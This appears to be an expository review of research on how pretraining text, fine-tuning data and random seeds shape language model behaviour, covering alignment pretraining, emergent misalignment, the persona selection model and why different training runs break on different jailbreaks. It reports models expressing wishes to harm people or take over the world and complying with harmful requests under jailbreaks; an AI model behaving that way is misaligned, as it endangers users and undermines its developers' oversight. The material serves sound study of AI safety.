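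To compare all the biases together, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models built on the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, and models built on different ones were 1.33 apart. When the researchers grouped the models by instruction data instead, the average distances were 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them, close to the 1.25 and 1.27 for a random grouping. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data adjusts them only slightly.

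The pretrained model matters more than the instruction data, but both groupings are loose. A *silhouette score* measures how well a grouping fits, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and about 0 means no grouping. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

Chance differences between training runs help explain why the groups are so loose. OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. In the paper's tables, the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, is between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations. The bias scores average only 0.07 to 0.11 in absolute value, so the noise is about as large as the biases. A researcher who trained one model per combination could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the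 data. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed between seeds.

The biases of six models that other teams had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction data. This partly answers the worry that the researchers' own fine-tuning was too light. They had trained only a small set of added weights and had cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

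The exchange shows that biases tend to follow the pretrained model. But OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as pretraining text, so it doesn't show which of the model's features is responsible. Measuring the effect of the text requires comparing models that differ only in their pretraining text.

### Pretraining text about AI

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, from research papers on deceptive AI to films with villains such as HAL 9000. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether learning to predict such text makes a model more likely to behave the same way.

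The study compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model's data was unfiltered. The second model's data excluded most text about AI, along with text about hostile non-human characters, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth models had the unfiltered data plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

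The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

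| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than removing the existing text about AI. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. The third model's 51% could also mean that it had no preference between the two actions, since random guessing would give 50%.

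The drop from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents indicates that the fourth model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, in the same two-option format, so the model may have learned partly to recognise the option that sounds well behaved.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the fourth model 9%. The gap between them had been 36 points before post-training and was now 25, so roughly 70% of it survived. (This is only a rough comparison, because the earlier test didn't include the added instruction.)

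The documents about bad behaviour had no matching lasting effect. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the resulting models stayed more misaligned.

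Adding the good documents late also worked well. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout, which had about ten times as many. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. The various versions lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of ability.

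Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so the researchers trained only one model per condition. Their error bars measure variation between prompt formats, not between training runs. A difference of 6 points could therefore be due to chance, though a difference of 36 is unlikely to be.

The post-training was also a fairly weak test of how well the effects last. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or offensive requests, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by an AI. It included no reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), which leading companies now use heavily. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Ji and colleagues that is consistent with Tice's. They found that behaviour learned in pretraining survives further fine-tuning much better than behaviour learned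 in earlier fine-tuning, which is quickly erased.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), a larger study, was more cautious. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion weights on up to a billion tokens of such documents late in pretraining. In one experiment, the post-training examples were consistent with two different motives, and the added documents could steer the model towards one of them in simple cases. In another, the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules but demonstrated only some of them. The model reliably learned only rules demonstrated in the added documents or the post-training data. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough public evidence to say that the method can solve the central difficulties of making powerful AI systems behave as intended.

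### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, an experiment by Betley and colleagues earlier that year. They fine-tuned several assistants on examples that answered programming requests with code that had security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general prompts. Some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*, and it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

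Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two comparison sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the broad misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, isn't enough to cause it. The cause must involve the context in which the assistant provides the insecure code.

This doesn't contradict the exchange experiment, in which the fine-tuning data mattered less than the pretrained model. That experiment compared Tulu-2 and Flan, two fairly similar collections of ordinary requests with useful answers, while Betley and colleagues chose their data to be harmful. As with the rectangles that varied only in length, a source of variation accounts for little when its values are similar, so the exchange experiment can't show how far an unusual collection could change a model.

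Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI systems doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this and found no reduction.

### The persona selection model

One explanation for these results is that training examples teach a model what kind of character to portray. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets out this theory. It presents the theory as a summary of ideas others had already proposed.

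According to the theory, a model learns during pretraining to predict text by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters. For example, if a man in a story wants a job and a friend applying for the same job asks him for a reference, predicting the next sentence requires some representation of what the man wants. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, or *personas*. On this account, post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and most of what an AI system does follows from that character's traits.

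On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. An invented calculation shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper and 1% to it being a saboteur. A careful helper gives insecure code in 1% of answers, and a saboteur does so in 50%. After one insecure answer, the odds are 99 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.5, or 0.99 to 0.5, so the probability of a saboteur is 34%. After a second, it is 96%. A saboteur is also more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects, so training on insecure code makes those answers more likely too.

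If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would be about equally likely to provide it, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1. This fits the comparison set of educational code and a later finding that Marks and colleagues describe. Researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the prompts to have the user explicitly ask for insecure code, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

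Real training adjusts weights without carrying out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning is only an update of probabilities. They make the looser claim that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had been given no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

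Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Post-training seems unlikely to reward such claims, but they would make sense if the model were drawing on human characters from its pretraining text.

Measurements inside models are more persuasive because researchers can alter what they find and see whether behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned. Misbehaviour increased when they amplified the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis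 is present in base models, which also suggests that post-training uses characters already there.

The theory also predicts that stories about AI systems will shape the Assistant, because the model learns in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment by Tice and colleagues as showing this for both good and bad behaviour. The experiment supports the prediction strongly for good behaviour but less so for bad behaviour, because the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the model trained on unfiltered data.

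### What would count against the theory

An assistant that behaved unlike any plausible person or fictional character would be evidence against the persona selection model. One apparent example is that models with advanced mathematical skills have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Another is that some near-gibberish strings can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no ordinary character would find them persuasive.

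Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the model's limited ability to portray the character. They compare the model to a novelist who believes water boils at 50°C and so has a clever character say it. This explanation may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because someone could explain almost any strange behaviour as a failed portrayal. A better test would be to predict, before training a model on unusual data, how its behaviour will change on unrelated subjects.

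In another experiment, they wrote a user's message that set a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and asked for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

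If a model only simulated the Assistant when the Assistant spoke, we would not expect it to favour heads when writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues accept that this preference for heads is evidence against the most extreme version of the theory, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's traits spread to other text the model writes. Another is that post-training gives the model preferences of its own, separate from any character.

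Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, as in programs that learned superhuman chess without seeing a human game. As companies do more post-training, they may therefore create behaviour that the Assistant's character doesn't explain. They say they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

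### Whether companies' models become alike

If training data shapes behaviour this much, companies that train on similar text should end up with similar models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues looked for this similarity in more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. They used 100 real user requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model at a temperature of 1.

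One study compared answers using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

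Randomly paired answers had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the pairs were answers to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike by comparison, whether people or models wrote them. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a guide to the similarity scale.

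Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request.

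Some similarity remains unexplained, since Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of their pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But this figure comes from their test of how much a single model repeats itself, so the excess is weak evidence of similarity between different companies' models. We should also expect one model to repeat itself, given the narrowing effect of post-training. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The low end is close to the typical similarity of two different ideas, although the two studies calculated these figures slightly differently.

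Comparing the ideas in the answers gives more direct evidence that models from different companies agree. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in answers from 43 of the original study's models. Jiang and colleagues had also described a smaller group of answers that compared time to a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the answers from those 43 models. Answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most other subjects would show less agreement.

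People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just reflect what humans write. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online volunteers, but abandoned it as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The prompt can also reduce the concentration. Across the 12 subjects, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude could classify. The most effective rewordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced this to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly, and Claude could classify fewer of the answers.

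Neither study changed any training data, so neither can show that shared data causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' text as possible causes, but leave the question open. Settling it would require training models with and without the shared text, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI.

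## Repeating the same training with a different random seed

Researchers can train a model again, changing only the training seed, to see how much its behaviour depends on chance.

In pretraining, the seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The order matters because training adjusts the weights a little after each batch, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. In fine-tuning, most of the weights come from an existing model, so the seed sets only the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds.

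Two training runs can fit the same data equally well and still produce models that behave differently on other inputs. Suppose that in the refund assistant's training chats, every approved refund was under $50 and went to a polite customer, and every denied one was larger and involved a rude customer. A model that decides by the amount and a model that decides by the customer's tone would do equally well on these chats and on new ones like them. But if a rude customer asked for $20, the first model would approve the refund and the second would deny it. Which rule a model learns may depend on the seed.

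According to MIT Technology Review's *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (2020), Google researchers repeated the same training many times for several kinds of AI system, including 50 versions of one image recognition model. Models that all passed the usual test could differ widely on tests designed to expose differences between them. The researchers called this problem *underspecification*.

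Models trained with different seeds can also differ in their individual answers on the usual test. Two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right might miss the same 30, or they might share no errors and disagree on 60.

### Early evidence from BERT

Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a Google language model that researchers mostly used to classify text. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), changing only the seeds. One seed set the order of the examples and another set the starting values of the final layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On the three tasks with little data, some runs did only about as well as always giving the most common label. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3, compared with published scores of about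 70 for the same model.

The order of the examples and the starting weights mattered about equally, but neither explained much alone. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across all runs, and still 5.8 or 5.9 points among runs that shared either the order or the starting weights. Fixing one of them therefore removed only about 6% to 10% of the variance (the standard deviation squared), so most of the variance came from the particular combination of the two.

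The effect of the seed also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five fine-tuning seeds and found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on RTE but only 0.3 on QQP, a test of whether two questions are duplicates.

These experiments repeated only the fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Most research on BERT had used the single set of weights that Google released, so a finding might be true of those weights but not of the training procedure that produced them. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them on QQP and did worse than all of them on a reading test, although small differences in the training set-up may partly explain this.

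Sellam and colleagues also published a way to calculate error bars for a training procedure. A program repeatedly draws random samples of the training runs and the test questions and recalculates the result each time. The error bars therefore account for chance in both the training and the choice of questions.

### Fifty runs of small text-writing models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining for models that write text. It added nine runs to an existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for 50 in total. Every run used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens.

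Average accuracy was similar across runs of the same size, but the runs often chose different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured this with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Models this small get many questions wrong and can choose different wrong answers, so more accurate models would probably agree more often.

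Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers. Their training error suddenly jumped and their accuracy fell. Statistics of their weights began to look unusual long before their scores dropped, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until the run had completed about 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

Scores on tests of gender bias varied a lot between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias.

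### When runs move apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size to find out when during training the differences appear. They compared the runs' next-token probabilities using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. To calculate it, they multiplied each token's probability in one run by the logarithm of its ratio to the token's probability in the other run, and added up the results. If one run gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "around" 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.67), or about 0.08.

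They found four phases.

| Training steps | Difference between runs | What the models' predictions look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | probabilities that match how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | the first use of context, which differs between runs |
| after 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | better use of context, including text much earlier in the prompt |

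The models' predictions improved throughout, even as the runs moved apart. Similarly, two hikers who take different paths from the same car park can both get closer to the summit while getting farther from each other.

Predictions from different runs became similar again faster in the larger models. In the smallest models, they differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. The runs agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and varied more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differed more after training than before it. We might therefore expect a model's behaviour on unusual subjects to depend more on the training run, although this study measured only next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of text.

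### Which harmful requests a model refuses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals depend on the particular training run. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. They started with public base models with a billion weights each, trained on 25 *data recipes*, which are collections of pretraining text that differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. Each recipe had three models, pretrained with different seeds.

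The researchers gave all 75 base models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, and so produced 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1. A model may refuse a prompt in one sample and not in another, so the researchers measured the share of the 20 answers to each prompt that weren't refusals. They then calculated the correlation between two models' shares across all the prompts. A high correlation means the prompts most likely to get past one model are also most likely to get past the other.

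Twenty answers still leave some noise in each rate, so even identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and used the agreement between them to estimate the model's *reliability*, meaning how well its rates would correlate with rates from 20 fresh answers. The correction is:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

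For example, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes about 0.95.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation for all 25 recipes. Even models that share neither a run nor a recipe correlate fairly strongly, partly because some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse. All 150 models also had the same design and post-training examples.

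For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate how difficult each harmful request was for a given model and how effective each wording was, then subtract both effects. The gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Each run therefore seems to have its own weaknesses to particular combinations of request and wording.

These weaknesses were distinctive enough to identify a run. Given one model's rates, the researchers could always pick out the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 runs. With just 50 random prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. For models from unfamiliar runs, they identified the data recipe correctly in 24 out of 50 cases.

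The wording that most often got past one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of cases when both models came from the same training run, but in 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. A safety tester's findings about one model may therefore not apply to its retrained replacement.

The gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and with different safety examples in post-training. The automatic judge that labelled the answers was less reliable. It counted 52.8% of them as non-refusals, but an audit reduced this estimate to 27.8%. To check whether the judge was creating the gap, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. They found a gap of 0.156 without the correction for noise. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, because they used so few models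 and prompts.

These results suggest another reading of Itzhak and colleagues' finding that cognitive biases followed the pretrained model more than the instruction data. They used one pretraining run each of OLMo and T5, so part of the apparent effect of the model's design or pretraining data may have come from the particular run.

By contrast, earlier research on BERT, cited by Chang and colleagues, found that a new pretraining seed changed fewer of the model's answers than a new fine-tuning seed did. The results may differ because fine-tuning BERT usually meant training a new final layer from random starting weights, often on little data, while the post-training seed in the refusal study changed only the order of a large set of examples.

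### Why the overall refusal rate depends more on the data

Chang and colleagues also measured how often each model failed to refuse, averaged over all the prompts. They estimated that the data recipe accounted for the largest share of the variance in this average.

| Source | Share of the variance in average rates (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49 | 12 to 70 |
| Pretraining run | 32 | 16 to 59 |
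| Post-training seed | 19 | 11 to 37 |

The intervals overlap so much that the pretraining run could matter more than the recipe even here.

The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the averages. Suppose model A fails to refuse three requests 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. Model B's rates are 20%, 30% and 70%, so its average is 10 points higher, but its rates correlate perfectly with A's. Model C's rates are 60%, 20% and 10%, so its average is the same as A's, but the correlation between their rates is −0.79.

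Changing the data recipe seems to move many of a model's rates in the same direction, as between A and B. A new pretraining run raises some rates and lowers others, as between A and C, though by much less. Most of these changes cancel out when averaged over thousands of prompts.

The recipes' average rates were also close together, with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by about 3.4 points. If researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they would rank the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time.

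The data recipe's share would probably be larger if some of the 25 recipes had included text meant to change how a model acts, such as the documents about well-behaved AI in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

The 3.4-point figure also gives a rough idea of how much chance could have affected that experiment, which had only one model per condition. If its models varied by this much, the difference between two models trained on the same data would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points (3.4 × √2). That is enough to explain the smaller effects but not the largest. The experiment's models were larger and took a different test, so their scores may have varied by a different amount.

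### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues then pretrained one of their base models twice more with the original seed. Both reruns used the same starting weights and data order as the original, so only rounding noise and differences in hardware and software could make the results differ.

This was enough to produce a substantially different model. In short test runs, the weights differed slightly after the first step. By the end of a full rerun, they differed from the original's by 94% as much as the weights from a run with a different seed did.

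The researchers gave the reruns the usual post-training and compared the models' refusals. The average correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a run, 0.844 between models from different runs with the same seed, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds on the same data. Repeating the seed therefore produced less than a fifth of the extra agreement that came from sharing a run. In a separate test, runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, agreed no more than runs that shared neither.

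These refusals, then, depend on the whole sequence of adjustments in one run. The seed fixes the starting point and the order of the training text, but tiny differences grow as training continues. According to Alto Adige's *A rendere imprevedibili le IA è una questione di matematica*, research led by Pulin Gong at the University of Sydney also found that extremely small differences in a model's starting conditions can lead to different results, even without any variation in data order or hardware noise.

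The reruns repeated only one base model, and the pattern reversed on harmless requests. There, models from the first rerun and the original run correlated at 0.793, compared with 0.851 for models trained with different seeds. If the finding holds, a developer who lost a model's weights couldn't expect to recover its exact pattern of refusals by training again with the same data and seed.

### Fine-tuning again with a new seed

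In the refusal study, repeating post-training with a new seed hardly changed which prompts a model failed to refuse. Other experiments show that the fine-tuning seed can greatly affect a model's overall scores.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small assistants, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers. They used five seeds for each combination of model and collection, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama's score after four passes through one collection was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. When the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, the randomness of sampling added to the randomness of training.

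Every combination made the model more harmful than before, even though the data contained nothing harmful. Changing the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Someone comparing two ways of preserving safety could easily mistake a nine-point difference between seeds for a real improvement.

This happened to Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing ways to choose and order the training data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

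| Seed | Average score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers had measured. Much of it came from the logic questions, whose possible answers were "true", "false" and "unknown". In one configuration, a new seed cut the model's accuracy on "true" cases from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its accuracy on the other two hardly changed. The researchers think the new seed changed the model's default answer rather than its ability to reason.

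They also calculated how many runs they would need to detect a real difference between two methods. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of D points, the formula is:

runs per method = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 ÷ D)²

Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. These run counts are rough too, because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, one of them much worse than the others.

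All three models still reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek, which the original models had never done in 1,000 attempts. Fine-tuning therefore produced this behaviour reliably, although the models' scores varied.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a similar result for political views. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data with different balances of political opinion, using three seeds each time. Agreement scores varied between seeds, but models trained on unbalanced data amplified the imbalance with every seed.

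Small differences are less likely to hold up when training is repeated. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights appeared to improve as its fine-tuning data grew to 2,600 examples. Its error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, and one of the steps was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4% whatever the amount of data. The original significance test had accounted for chance in the choice of test questions but not in training.

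### Larger models

The main limit of this evidence is that the models are small. The refusal study's models had at most a billion weights, and repeating the pretraining of much larger models is expensive.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) appear to have published the largest set of repeated pretraining runs, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on the same 210 billion tokens, in the same order but from different starting weights. Final scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. The standard deviation was 1.75 points on a test of 164 programming problems, where the models averaged 12%.

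Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger variation on individual tests over eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed, though HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable.

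All of these were base models, and the researchers measured abilities such as reasoning and coding. They didn't test whether repeated runs would refuse the same requests after post-training. Other researchers can't run that test on the 7-billion-weight models because the models' weights aren't public, as van der Wal and colleagues note.

No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports that an OpenAI developer known online as Roon claimed a model's personality can shift with every training run, even when the data stays the same. Roon was in a position to know, but he made the remark informally and gave no measurements.

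It is unclear from the small models whether differences between runs shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' next-token probabilities became more alike late in training, which suggests that they might. In the refusal study, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. That decline is too small, and the range of sizes too narrow, to predict what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

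## How much variation each source accounts for

A new training run, a new prompt or a new random draw can each change whether a model refuses a request. To compare the sizes of these effects, researchers have to vary more than one source in the same experiment. The usual design gives every prompt to every model several times and turns each answer into a score. An analysis of variance then treats each score as a sum:

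score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + sampling

A model's effect is its average score minus the overall mean, and a prompt's effect is the average score on that prompt minus the same mean. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives a predicted score for that model on that prompt. The interaction is the difference between this prediction and the model's actual average on the prompt. The sampling effect is the difference between that average and the score of a single answer.

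If every model answers every prompt equally often, the variances of these four parts add up to the total variance. Dividing each part's variance by the total gives that part's variance share.

### One answer or an average of twenty

Suppose two models each receive two harmful requests. A refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0. The table gives the models' refusal rates.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
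|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The models' averages lie 0.15 above and below the overall mean of 0.55, so the variance due to the model is 0.15², or 0.0225. The prompts' averages lie 0.25 above and below the mean, so the variance due to the prompt is 0.25², or 0.0625. If the model and prompt did not interact, model A would refuse prompt 1 at a rate of 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.95. The actual rate is 0.9. The other three rates also differ by 0.05 from what they would be without interaction, so the variance due to the interaction is 0.05², or 0.0025.

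Each answer scores 1 or 0, so if the refusal rate is r, the variance of the score is r × (1 − r). For the four rates in the table, this is 0.09, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, which averages 0.16. The total variance is 0.2475, so sampling accounts for about 65% of it.

If a researcher draws 20 answers for each model and prompt and analyses their averages, the sampling variance falls by a factor of 20, to 0.008, and the other variances stay the same.

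| Source | Share for single answers (%) | Share for averages of 20 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 25 | 65 |
| Model | 9 | 24 |
| Interaction | 1 | 3 |
| Sampling | 65 | 8 |

Even for the same models, each source's share of the variation depends on whether the scores are for single answers or averages over many answers. A user who wants to know why one answer differed from another needs the shares for single answers, while a tester comparing refusal rates needs the shares for averages. A claim such as "sampling accounts for 8% of the variation" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many answers went into each score.

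### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues used this design to study creativity. They gave twelve models ten prompts, each asking for a list of uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. The models ranged from Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. A program rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer.

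| Source | Originality (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41 | 51 |
| Prompt | 36 | 4 |
| Interaction | 12 | 11 |
| Sampling | 11 | 34 |

Both columns come from the same answers, so the shares depend on which behaviour the researchers measure, even when the models and prompts stay the same.

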